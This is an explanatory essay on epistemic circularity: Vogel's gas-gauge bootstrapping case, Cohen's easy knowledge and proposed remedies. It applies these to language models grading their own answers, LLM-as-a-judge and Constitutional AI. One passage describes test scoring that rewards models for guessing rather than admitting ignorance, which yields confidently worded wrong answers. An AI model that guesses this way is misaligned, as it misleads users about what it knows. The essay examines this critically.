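# Bootstrapping and Easy Knowledge: Can a Language Model Certify Its Own Reliability?

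## What does it mean for a model to certify its own reliability?

Epistemic circularity is a suspected flaw in arguments that rely on a source to show that the same source is reliable. A source can be anything whose outputs people take as reports about the world, such as a gas gauge, a witness, eyesight or a language model. It is reliable if its outputs tend to be correct over some stated range of questions. The philosopher William Alston gave the term this meaning in the 1980s, but the worry is older. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Thomas Reid wrote in the eighteenth century that using reason to show that reason is reliable would be as ridiculous as finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. The problem is now also practical, because developers use language models to grade answers, including answers that the same model wrote.

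Suppose a developer asks a language model 1,000 questions, then shows it each question again with its answer and asks whether the answer is right. The model approves 850 answers and rejects 150. The developer reports on this basis that the model is reliable, although nobody has checked any of the answers against a textbook.

Whether the 150 rejections are any evidence that the model can tell good answers from bad depends on how it produces its answers and verdicts. They seem to be evidence because the model rejected 15% of its own work, whereas Reid's man would call himself honest whether or not he was.

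### Answerer and grader

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers usually build one by training a program to predict each word in an enormous body of writing from the words before it, which is called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the next stage, post-training, as a refinement of this base model. For instance, developers may reward outputs that people prefer, or outputs that pass a factual check in fields such as mathematics and programming.

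To answer a question, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same question can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The paper also gives a reason why such guesses survive post-training. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Some of the developer's 1,000 answers are probably such guesses, worded as confidently as the rest.

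A model can be turned into a grader just by changing the prompt. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model answer a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. They then gave the same model the question and its answer and asked it to choose between "True" and "False". The probability that the model assigns to "True" is its grade, and a cut-off at one half turns the grades into approvals and rejections. Nothing in the prompt identifies who wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model typically has no explicit way to distinguish text it generated from text supplied by someone else, so calling the answer "its own" describes the experimental setup. The same model can both answer and grade, as in the developer's case, or one model can grade another's answers.

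Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, calls the one-model arrangement same-model self-verification. The philosopher David Barnett uses "self-verification" for the cruder practice of accepting a source's direct statement that it is reliable, as in Reid's case. The developer instead collected the model's verdicts on 1,000 separate questions about presidents, chemistry or whatever else the test covered, then added them up to arrive at the claim about reliability.

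### Critiques, votes, rubrics and constitutions

A true-or-false question is the simplest form of self-evaluation. In self-critique, the model writes what is wrong with its answer and usually produces a revised one. The critique can be useful even when nobody trusts it as a verdict, because a reader can check a specific objection.

Another method uses no grader. The developer draws several answers to one question and keeps the most frequent. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate a related technique with five answers to the question of who the third US president was: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. A vote would correctly pick Jefferson. In their experiments, they put the five answers into the grader's prompt before asking about one of them, rather than counting votes, and this improved the grading on short-answer tasks.

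For longer work, such as a research summary or a piece of software, a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" leaves out too much, so developers often write a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements that a grader checks one at a time. A model used as the grader is usually called an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes this as a powerful model paired with judging instructions, used because human experts judge better but are too expensive to use at scale. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the model still has to judge whether a given summary meets it, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise in such verdicts, even from advanced models. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts helped consistently, though the gains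 shrank as more votes were added.

Here, a constitution is a written set of principles for a model's conduct. An AI feedback model provides the grades used, in place of human ratings, to train another model.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, combined these parts into a training method at the AI company Anthropic. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. When the assistant complied, the researchers had it criticise its reply under one of 16 principles and rewrite the reply to remove the harm. They repeated this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, this new model produced two replies to each prompt. A feedback model, typically one that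 had only been pre-trained, received both replies with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which was better. The researchers used its probabilities for the two options as labels to train a preference model, which scores replies. They then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards replies with high scores. No human labelled harmfulness during training, although people supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and crowdworkers compared the finished assistants with others.

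Anthropic no longer uses that version of the method. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its model Claude, which replaces the list of standalone principles with long explanations of how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Claude itself uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the ground truth, which is the correct answer as determined without relying on the model being tested. If a model names ten capital cities and eight match an atlas, its accuracy on those questions is 80%.

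Agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answer. It is the share of cases in which two verdicts coincide, and both can be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it returned 2 or 3 every time. The correct count is 1, so any vote over the ten trials would have produced a wrong answer. Agreement with an outside judge has the same limitation. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) shows that base models can already approximate the scores a judge will give their answers. Such a prediction succeeds whenever it matches the judge, even when the judge is mistaken.

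A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. For example, a model that gets half its answers right and rates every answer at 50% is well calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues compared accuracy with calibration across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and saw no noticeable correlation between the two.

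The developer's figure of 850 in 1,000 measures agreement, as a self-approval rate: the share of its own answers that a model marks as correct. It doesn't measure calibration, because the developer recorded only yes or no and discarded the probabilities. Measuring accuracy would require an answer key.

### What someone might conclude from 850 approvals

Readers of the developer's report could interpret "the model is reliable" in different ways. A user who sees an approval next to a particular answer may conclude that *this answer is right*. A manager deciding whether to buy the system may conclude that *the answerer is accurate*, perhaps that about 85% of its answers are correct. An engineer who wants to filter out bad answers automatically may conclude that *the grader judges well*, meaning that it approves correct answers and rejects wrong ones.

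A model can answer questions reliably without grading its answers reliably, and vice versa. If an answerer is right 95% of the time and the grader approves everything, the grader's verdicts are correct in 95% of cases, yet it never catches an error. If the answerer is right on only 300 of 1,000 questions and the grader approves exactly those 300, the self-approval rate is just 30%, but the grading is perfect. A high self-approval rate is therefore a poor guide to the grader's quality.

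*LUMOS* (2026), which includes a test of how well models assess proposed answers, compares each verdict with the ground truth and counts how many correct and how many wrong answers the grader approved and rejected. These counts give the grader's hit rate, the share of correct answers it approves, and its false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers it approves. A good grader has a high hit rate and a low false-approval rate. The developer knows only that the grader approved 850 answers, and nobody has found out how many of those are wrong.

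The user and the manager both depend on the engineer's claim. An approval is evidence for a particular answer only if the grader is more likely to approve correct answers than wrong ones, and the total is evidence about the answerer only under the same condition. There is some reason to hope that the grader can tell them apart, since recognising a correct answer often seems easier than producing one. Kalai and colleagues use a base model's own probabilities to classify statements as valid or erroneous, and prove that, under certain conditions, its error rate in producing text is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying. Under those conditions, a model that rarely produces errors must also be a good classifier. But the invalid statements in their classification problem are random errors, while a grader in the developer's position faces the model's own errors, which the model assigned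 enough probability to generate. Kadavath and colleagues found that these are harder to judge, as models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

Results also vary considerably between models and subjects. Phalod tested several small open models and measured how often the grader scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 0.5. Qwen-7B reached 0.886 on difficult reasoning questions but only 0.667 on questions built around common misconceptions. TinyLlama scored 0.363 on the misconception questions, so it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones, which Phalod could establish because he had the answer keys.

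### Justification, knowledge and reliabilism

Philosophers would ask whether the developer is justified in believing that the grader judges well. A belief is justified if it is held on a proper basis, rather than from wishful thinking or a hunch. A justified belief can still be false, as when a normally careful witness makes an honest mistake.

To know something, a person must believe it, and the belief must be true and justified. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these conditions are not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains. For example, someone who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but got it right by luck.

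Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman, who set out the best-known version in 1979, counted a process as reliable if well over half of the beliefs it produces are true, though not necessarily all. The simple form of the theory does not require the believer to have checked the process, or even thought about it.

That last feature matters for the developer. If the grader judges well, then on a simple reliabilist view someone who trusts its approvals has justified beliefs about which answers are right, even without an answer key. It would then seem a small step to combine those beliefs and conclude that the grader is reliable, as Roxanne, a driver in a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, does with her gas gauge. Do the 850 approvals give the developer any reason to believe that the grader judges well?

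## What are the gas-gauge case and the problem of easy knowledge?

Jonathan Vogel introduced the case of Roxanne in "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000) to show that reliabilism must be wrong. Roxanne's car has a reliable gas gauge, and she believes whatever it reads, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) adds that she cannot see into the tank and does not remember whether she filled it recently, so she has no other way to tell how much gas she has.

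One day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she combines the two beliefs and notes that the reading was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she notes another correct reading. After ten days she has a log of ten correct readings and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel called this bootstrapping. Roxanne builds a track record for the gauge by treating its own readings as the facts she checks them against. In a later paper, "Epistemic Bootstrapping" (2008), he broke the reasoning into steps and named the process behind each one. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, reproduces the list, which runs roughly as follows:

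1. The tank is full. (Roxanne gets this from the gauge, which is in fact a reliable process.)
2. The gauge reads "full". (She gets this from eyesight.)
3. The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full. (This follows from steps 1 and 2.)
4. The gauge read accurately on this occasion. (This follows from step 3.)
5. Roxanne does the same on many other occasions.
6. The gauge is reliable. (She gets this by induction, that is, by generalising from the cases in her log.)

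Step 1 is the crucial step. Reliabilism does not require Roxanne to have checked the gauge. Since the gauge is in fact reliable, she is justified in believing that the tank is full. The remaining steps are ordinary: she looks at the dial to see what it reads, combines two beliefs into one, and generalises from a long run of success. A reliabilist who accepts step 1 therefore seems committed to saying that Roxanne has learned that her gauge is reliable.

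Vogel thought it obvious that Roxanne hasn't learned that her gauge is reliable. Suppose the needle had stuck at "full". She would have recorded the gauge as correct every day until the car ran out of gas. A reliabilist would not count her beliefs about the fuel level as justified, because reading a stuck gauge is not a reliable process. But she would reason in the same way and become equally confident whether the gauge was working or stuck, and neither log would show an error. To find out which gauge she had, she would need to check the fuel level another way, such as with a dipstick.

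### Can a reliabilist block the reasoning?

As Michael Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me*, nobody in the debate holds quite so simple a form of reliabilism. Alvin Goldman rejected it because it had no condition about defeaters, which are reasons to distrust a belief or its source. Such a condition would matter if a mechanic had warned Roxanne that the gauge was faulty, but she has had no warning. She merely lacks evidence that the gauge is reliable. Treating that lack as a defeater would require her to check the gauge before trusting it, and reliabilists reject that requirement.

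A reliabilist could instead accept the individual readings and object to how Roxanne combines them. Perhaps induction does not always produce a justified conclusion from justified premises. Long conjunctions are also a problem because, as Melchior notes, the case for a conjunction can be weaker than the case for each of its parts. If a gauge is right on 95% of days and its errors are independent, the chance that it was right on all of ten days is about 60%.

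Titelbaum has a variant that avoids both objections. Suppose Roxanne knows, before she looks at the gauge, that it is either reliable or "anti-reliable", meaning that its reading never matches the contents of the tank. She looks once, and the gauge reads "full". She believes that the tank is full and infers that the reading matches. An anti-reliable gauge would never produce a match, so she concludes that hers is reliable. She has used one reading and no induction. Apart from the gauge and her eyesight, she relies only on closure, the principle that someone justified in believing certain things is also justified in believing whatever those things jointly entail.

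Titelbaum writes "matches" where Vogel wrote "reads accurately", because accuracy suggests that the fuel level causes the reading. If a gauge reads "½" and half of Harvard's first-year students are women, the reading matches that proportion but is not an accurate reading of it. Roxanne can conclude from her premises at most that the gauge's reading matches the fuel level.

### Cohen's principle and basic knowledge

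Vogel originally presented bootstrapping as a problem for externalist theories, according to *Bootstrapping, evidentialist internalism, and rule circularity* (2013). On these theories, whether someone knows something can depend on facts they have no access to, such as whether a gauge works. In *Basic knowledge and the problem of easy knowledge*, Cohen (2002) argued that the problem extends well beyond externalism, to any theory that denies what he called KR, the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. He argued that such theories make it too easy to learn that sources are reliable.

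Cohen calls what such theories allow basic knowledge, which is knowledge that someone gains from a source without first knowing that the source is reliable. The idea is attractive because a small child seems to know that there is a dog in the room years before she can wonder whether eyesight is reliable. On this view, people first learn many ordinary facts and later use them to learn how their senses work and how far to trust them. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, lists nine philosophers who reject KR with various qualifications, including Goldman, William Alston, Robert Nozick, James Pryor and Ernest Sosa.

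### Easy knowledge through closure

Cohen's best-known example takes place in a furniture shop. His son wants a red table, and Cohen finds one that looks red. The boy worries that it may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and that if it is red, then it is not white with red lights shining on it. He concludes that it is not white with red lights shining on it.

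The logic is sound, and if KR is false, Cohen may well know that the table is red just from looking at it. By closure, he can then know that his son's worry is unfounded, even though he has done nothing to address it. A white table under red lights would look exactly the same, so the table's looking red can hardly rule out red lights. Cohen also found it strange that his background evidence would become irrelevant. He presumably knows something about how shops light their furniture, but on this reasoning he could rule out red lights without using that knowledge.

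He could come to know that there are no red lights by, for instance, looking up at the lamps or carrying the table to a window. McBride stresses that the problem is with this way of acquiring the knowledge, not with having it. The same shortcut is available for other sources. Danny says that he has a red table in his office, and his listener concludes that Danny has one and so did not make it up. In an example from Melchior, someone reads 73 degrees off a thermometer, believes it, and infers that the landlord has not tampered with the thermometer to make it falsely show 73.

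Peter Klein has objected that these conclusions are weaker than they look. "The table is not white with red lights shining on it" is true of any red table, regardless of how anyone came to believe that it was red, so it is hardly a finding about eyesight. Melchior replies that one more premise repairs the argument. Cohen knows from introspection that the table looked red to him. If he also knows that it is red, he can infer that his eyesight was accurate on this occasion.

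### Easy knowledge through a track record

Cohen's other version of the problem is bootstrapping, which applies to the senses as well as to gauges. Someone sees a table that looks red and believes that it is red, then sees a chair that looks blue and believes that it is blue. Each time, she notes that her colour vision was right, and after a few dozen objects she concludes that it is reliable. The red-table argument rules out one possible error about one table, while the track record, if it is any good, supports a general claim about her colour vision, including how it will perform on objects she has not seen yet.

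The problem also arises for dogmatism, a view Pryor defended in 2000. According to dogmatism, if someone seems to see a hand in front of her and has no reason for doubt, she is justified in believing that a hand is there, even without prior justification for believing that eyesight is reliable. Unlike reliabilists, dogmatists hold that the experience itself provides the justification. They need not defend Roxanne's trust in the gauge, because looking at a needle is not an experience of fuel. But they do hold that a glance at a table can justify the belief that it is red. The person looking also knows by introspection that the table looks red, so she can start a track record for her own eyes.

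Some forms of evidentialism, the view that knowledge depends on a person's evidence, face the same problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an evidentialist who rejects KR allows people to know something from their evidence without knowing that such evidence reliably indicates the truth. They can then use what they have learnt to show that the evidence is reliable.

Cohen concluded that the theories with this problem are exactly those that allow a source to provide knowledge before anyone knows that it is reliable. Titelbaum thinks Cohen has not quite shown this, because he constructed bootstrapping cases only for several particular theories. Some theory that requires prior information about reliability could still have the problem. A general proof would need a precise definition of bootstrapping, and Titelbaum notes that philosophers have hardly tried to give one.

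### Why not simply accept KR?

Under KR, Roxanne's reasoning would fail at step 1. She does not know that the gauge is reliable, so she does not know that the tank is full, and she has nothing to enter in her log.

As Cohen worded it, though, KR does not require the knowledge of reliability to come first. Coherentists hold that beliefs become knowledge together, once they support one another well enough. On that view, Roxanne could come to know how much fuel she had on each of the ten days at the same time as she came to know that the gauge was reliable, and this would satisfy KR. But James Van Cleve observed that she would have gone through the same steps as before, with no new information. To rule out her reasoning, the principle has to say that she must know the gauge is reliable *before* she can learn anything from it. *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* likewise argues that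 the dispute is about priority, meaning which beliefs a person must be justified in holding before she can be justified in holding others.

The stricter principle seems sensible for gas gauges, since Roxanne can test hers with a dipstick. But she must then know that the dipstick is reliable and that her eyesight is good enough to read it. She could check these too, but only with other sources that she knows to be reliable. Her sources are limited, so eventually she must either trust one she has not checked, which the principle forbids, or return to one whose reliability was already in question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the ancient problem of the criterion: we can't tell which beliefs are true until we know which sources are reliable, and we can't tell which sources are reliable until we know which beliefs are true. If both claims are correct, nobody knows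 anything.

Using two sources to confirm each other's reliability does not obviously show that either is reliable. Melchior imagines someone who checks one thermometer against another and asks how that person could know that both are accurate. If each could establish the other's reliability, he argues, Roxanne could treat her gauge on Monday and on Tuesday as two sources and use each to confirm the other. Comparing thermometers is a somewhat better test than Roxanne's, because their readings can differ and her log can never record a mismatch, but two thermometers with the same fault would still agree.

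So a theory of knowledge appears to have to choose between making some knowledge too easy and making all knowledge impossible. Van Cleve thinks the choice is real and that we must allow bootstrapping to avoid scepticism. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) puts the case for allowing it as a question: if a method really is legitimate, why shouldn't someone use it to certify its own legitimacy? Melchior adds a third option, giving up closure, though few philosophers are comfortable with that either. Roxanne would then know that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", and see that the reading must therefore be right, but still not know that it is right.

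### The older argument about perception

Some philosophers had taken sides on this choice before Vogel and Cohen gave it its present form. Alston, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), considered how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. But to check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, someone else has to look out the window or at a photograph, and so relies on sense perception again. Even if 97% of the sampled beliefs turned out to be true, the evidence for that figure would have come from sense perception.

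Alston distinguished this from the crudest kind of circular argument, in which the conclusion is also one of the premises. The premises here are reports about goldfinches and trees, and "perception is reliable" is not among them. The person making the argument relies on it only in practice, by trusting her eyes. Alston argued that the argument can still justify its conclusion. If a perceptual belief is justified simply because it rests on sense experience and there are no strong reasons against it, then she is justified in believing the premises before she has any justified view about perception in general. She can then infer from them that perception is reliable. But the argument cannot persuade someone who seriously doubts his senses, because he would not accept the premises.

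By 1993, Alston was less satisfied with this sort of defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him complaining that it offers "a stone instead of bread", because if crystal balls are reliable, a crystal-ball gazer can also use their track record to show that they are. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to separate trustworthy sources from the rest, and the argument does not help with that.

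Richard Fumerton drew a harsher conclusion in 1995. He thought it plainly illegitimate to use perception to justify trusting perception, or memory to justify trusting memory. Externalist theories permit this, which he took as a powerful reason to think them false. Vogel's case supports Fumerton in one important respect. One can say of perception, as Alston did, that the argument fails only to persuade a sceptic. But Roxanne isn't arguing with a sceptic. She just doesn't know whether her gauge works, yet ten days of reading it seem to have taught her nothing about its reliability.

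### Bootstrapping and self-verification

Thomas Reid's much older comparison with asking a man whether he is honest only partly captures what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because the man makes a statement about his own honesty, while a gas gauge shows only how much fuel there is. Barnett separates these two ways of using a source to support its own reliability, and he illustrates the first, direct way with a traveller called Raymond.

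Raymond is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves answer them incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets an islander whose type he doesn't know and asks him, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. Barnett calls this self-verification. The islander is in fact a knight, just as Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable.

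A knave would also have said yes, since the correct answer for him is no. The reply is slight evidence that the islander is not a fool. If Raymond first thought the three types equally likely, and fools say yes half the time, the reply raises the probability that the islander is a knight from one in three to two in five, and raises the probability that he is a knave by the same amount. Raymond would have done better to ask whether two and two make four, because he already knows the answer and a knave would have got it wrong.

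Barnett thinks Raymond and Roxanne make essentially the same mistake of trusting a source, on any subject, without prior justification for thinking it reliable. Philosophers who allow that kind of trust must explain in some other way what the two do wrong, and forbidding belief in a source's claims about itself would not be enough. That rule would stop Raymond, but Roxanne could still complete her log, because every reading she trusts is about fuel.

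## Why does checking a source against itself fail, and does it always?

Roxanne could have marked every reading in her log correct before she looked at the gauge, because she was going to believe whatever it read. Most philosophers agree that such a log gives her no evidence that the gauge is reliable. They disagree about which of her steps went wrong, and so about which other circular arguments are just as bad.

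### Inquiries that cannot lose

An old idea in epistemology is that an investigation that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. Titelbaum traces it back through Karl Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable to Francis Bacon, and then makes it precise. He imagines a person who knows at one time, t₁, that she will investigate some claim p by a particular later time, t₂. He writes J for "is justified for her" and K for "she knows", and marks the time with a subscript. Her investigation is no-lose if three things are true:

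1. At t₁, p is not justified for her: ¬J₁p.
2. At t₁, she knows that the denial of p will not be justified for her at t₂: K₁[¬J₂¬p].
3. At t₁, she knows that if p is true, p will be justified for her at t₂: K₁[p → J₂p].

Suppose an investigator knows before she starts that her investigation may increase her support for p but cannot reduce it. Titelbaum argues that any theory of justification that allows such an investigation is false.

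In Roxanne's case, p is the claim that the gauge is reliable, and she begins with no justification for it. She knows that her log will never contain evidence against the gauge, because she will treat every reading as matching the fuel level. Titelbaum supposes that her brother drives or refills the car each day, so she can't learn anything from patterns in the readings. If she also knows that reliabilism is true, she knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing that it is. An ordinary driver would not know that, so most people who reasoned like Roxanne would not be conducting a no-lose investigation. But Titelbaum is objecting to the theory, and if reliabilism and closure are both true, a driver who knew enough epistemology could conduct one.

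He illustrates the absurdity with a story about a king. A jester named Giacomo arrives at the English court with some Italian noblemen, and the King has heard from an unreliable source that he is a ladies' man. The King orders him to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if he is a ladies' man and invent convincing ones if he isn't. Disobedience is punishable by death, and the Italians know the truth and would expose him. The King will therefore hear tales of seduction whether or not Giacomo is a ladies' man. In fact he is, and every tale is true. A theory that lets the King believe each tale must also, by closure, let him conclude that the rumour is correct, even though he ordered the tales that support it.

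In a variation, the King is called away, and an earl later confirms that the jester told plenty of such tales. The King knew in advance exactly which words the earl would use. If hearing them could still justify the King's belief, he would have a reason to seek out the earl's confirmation despite already knowing what it would be.

Titelbaum makes exceptions for people who may lose information. Suppose someone has evidence that there are memory-erasers who want people to have justified beliefs in their existence, but she also has a good reason to discount that evidence. If the erasers exist, they will remove the reason from her memory and leave the evidence. She then satisfies all three conditions, but the theory of justification is not at fault. Titelbaum also excludes claims and evidence whose truth depends on context, such as "today is Monday", and requires the later time to be specific.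 Someone who tests the positive integers one by one for some property will eventually find an example if one exists, and will never establish that none does, but she can't name a date by which she will have found it.

Vogel had already considered the complaint that Roxanne's procedure could have had only one result, and he was not convinced that this was a defect. He pointed out that people know they are conscious by some reliable process, and that process can't lead them to conclude that they are unconscious. Titelbaum replies that the consciousness case is not a no-lose investigation, because anyone able to investigate whether she is conscious already has justification for believing that she is.

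### What would have happened if the gauge were stuck?

A related diagnosis is that Roxanne's method is insensitive, meaning it would have led her to believe the gauge was reliable even if the gauge had been stuck. Robert Nozick held in 1981 that knowing something requires that a person would not believe it if it were false.

Sensitivity seems too strict as a condition on all knowledge. Suppose the customer in the furniture shop knows that shops hardly ever light white tables red, and concludes from this that the table in front of him is not a white one under red lights. He would have concluded the same thing if it were, so his belief is insensitive, but many people would say that it is knowledge. Nozick accepted that it is not knowledge, and gave up closure as a result.

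Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, keeps the condition but applies it only to checking. On his view, someone needs a sensitive method to check a claim, though she may be able to know the claim without having checked it. Roxanne has clearly not checked her gauge, but whether she knows that it is reliable remains open.

A source's own outputs can also reveal that it is unreliable. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and taking each to be the colour it looks. If the colours flickered, he would have reason to doubt his vision, so a session without flickering is slight evidence that it works. But the session would have gone the same way if red things always looked green to him. Cohen adds that he could have tested a narrower hypothesis, that his colour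 vision is reliable *if* he notices nothing odd. He could learn nothing about that from the session, yet the same bootstrapping reasoning would seem to confirm it.

### Is the last step the faulty one?

Many philosophers would like to say that Roxanne knows how much fuel she has and goes wrong only when she draws a conclusion about the gauge. In "Bootstrapping in General" (2010), Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule called No Feedback that would block that step. Cohen's simplified version applies when someone reasons from premises to an intermediate conclusion, and from there to a final one. If the premises don't support the final conclusion by themselves, the last inference doesn't justify it.

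Roxanne's premises are that the needle pointed to "full", then to "¼", and so on. Her intermediate conclusions are about how much fuel was in the tank. Ten needle positions by themselves are no evidence that the gauge works, so according to No Feedback she can't turn them into evidence by first inferring ten fuel levels from them.

Weisberg thought a general rule was necessary because people with good reason to trust a source can bootstrap too. His character Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, notes that the *Times* got it right, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence is true. She isn't entitled to even that small increase. Cohen agrees but thinks the explanation is simpler. Starla was justified in believing that the first sentence would be true before she opened the paper, so reading it only tells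 her its content. Cohen could call that sentence "Bill" without reading it, infer that Bill is true, and have no more reason than before to trust the next sentence.

Cohen's main objection to No Feedback is a dilemma about closure. If the rule applies to every kind of inference, Roxanne may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but may not conclude that the reading matches the tank, even though that follows immediately. If the rule applies only to induction, she can get around it by deduction. An oracle might tell her that if the gauge is ever right ten times in a row, it is reliable. She could then deduce from her log that it is reliable, and her reasoning would be as bad as before. Cohen raises the same dilemma for Vogel's later proposal that nobody can justify a belief in the reliability of a rule by applying that rule.

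Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, call Weisberg's blanket ban on this type of reasoning "both unwarranted and unwelcome". They argue that more modest restrictions, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to stop Roxanne. They cite Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980), which uses "bootstrapping" for a respectable practice in which a scientist uses a hypothesis to calculate quantities she needs to test that same hypothesis. The gas law, for example, says that pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature. She can measure a sample once, use the law to calculate the constant, and then measure the sample again under other conditions. She relies on the law in testing it, but her second set of measurements, unlike Roxanne's readings, could fail to fit the hypothesis being tested.

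Some reliabilists argue that their own theory implies her conclusion is unjustified. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, asks how reliable bootstrapping is as a method. People can apply it to working gauges, stuck gauges and crystal balls, and they will conclude that each is reliable. The method often produces false beliefs, so a reliabilist can say that it never justifies its conclusions. Hilary Kornblith defended reliabilism along similar lines in "A Reliabilist Solution to the Problem of Promiscuous Bootstrapping" (2009). According to Barnett, Kornblith holds that in typical cases someone can know that a source has made no errors without thereby knowing that it is reliable.

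Vogel had already objected that this depends on how one classifies Roxanne's reasoning. It is unreliable if classified as bootstrapping in general, but it would always give the right answer if classified more narrowly as bootstrapping from a working gauge. Briesen replies that reliabilists face this difficulty everywhere. A woman who sees a maple tree through her office window has used her eyes in good conditions, which is reliable, but she has also identified a tree through a solid obstruction, which usually isn't. Reliabilists therefore need a principled way to choose the right description, and Briesen expects a good one to give the right verdict on Roxanne as well. He does not supply one, so his defence depends on how likely it is that one can be found.

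Vogel also thought that reliabilists could not condemn circular reasoning, because they need it to answer the sceptic. Briesen thinks they need it for only part of that answer. A reliabilist needs no circular argument to reject the sceptic's assumption that justification always requires evidence. But to show that her beliefs about the world are justified, she would have to argue from the fact that she has a hand to the conclusion that her experience of it is accurate. This is bootstrapping, which Briesen is prepared to give up.

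A further problem affects every view that faults only the last step. Suppose, as Barnett does, that the gauge has five possible readings and that an unreliable gauge picks among them at random. An unreliable gauge would then have about a 1 in 10 million chance of being right ten days in a row. So if Roxanne is justified in believing that her gauge was right on all ten days, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable, since an unreliable gauge could have done this only by an enormous coincidence. Small risks of error do accumulate over ten readings, but not enough to avoid the problem. If a reliable gauge is right 99.9% of the time, it will get all ten readings right about 99% of the time.

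### Trusting the gauge about fuel

Barnett holds that nobody should trust an unverified source about anything. On this view, Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full, and her conclusion about the gauge is unjustified simply because her beliefs about the fuel were unjustified.

However, a rule about belief alone would miss cases where someone bootstraps without believing what they are told. In Barnett's example, Alice visits an island like Raymond's and meets someone she knows is either a knight or a knave, and she thinks the two equally likely. He tells her that it will rain. She doesn't quite believe him, but she becomes a little more confident that it will rain, and therefore a little more confident that he is a knight.

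Barnett handles such cases using the source's *expected reliability*, the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by their probabilities. For Alice it is ½ × 100% + ½ × 0%, or 50%. If she has no other evidence about the weather, she should give the islander's forecast a probability of 50%, the same as before she heard it. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing between two answers, its expected reliability is 75%, and she should be 75% confident in what it says.

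The same arithmetic works for Roxanne. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her gauge is perfect and that its needle lands at random on one of five readings, and that the five fuel levels are equally likely. The gauge's expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 20%, or 60%, so when it reads "full", she should be 60% confident that the tank is full. The reading should not change her view of the gauge, because a perfect gauge and a random one were equally likely to read "full". After ten days she should still think the gauge is 50% likely to be perfect, and that her log is only slightly more than 50% likely to be free of errors. If she had checked the ten readings against a perfectly accurate dipstick, ten matches would have raised the odds that the gauge was perfect from even to nearly 10 million to one, and a single mismatch would have shown that it was not.

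Barnett also applies this approach to sources that report on their own reliability. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If he says that another islander is a knight, and she had thought that 50% likely, she should now be 75% confident of it. If he says that he himself is a knight, she should be only 67% confident. The figure is lower because a fool who is wrong about himself always errs by calling himself a knight. Barnett regards this as an ordinary sampling bias, like that of a medical test that gives too many positives, rather than a separate fault of circularity.

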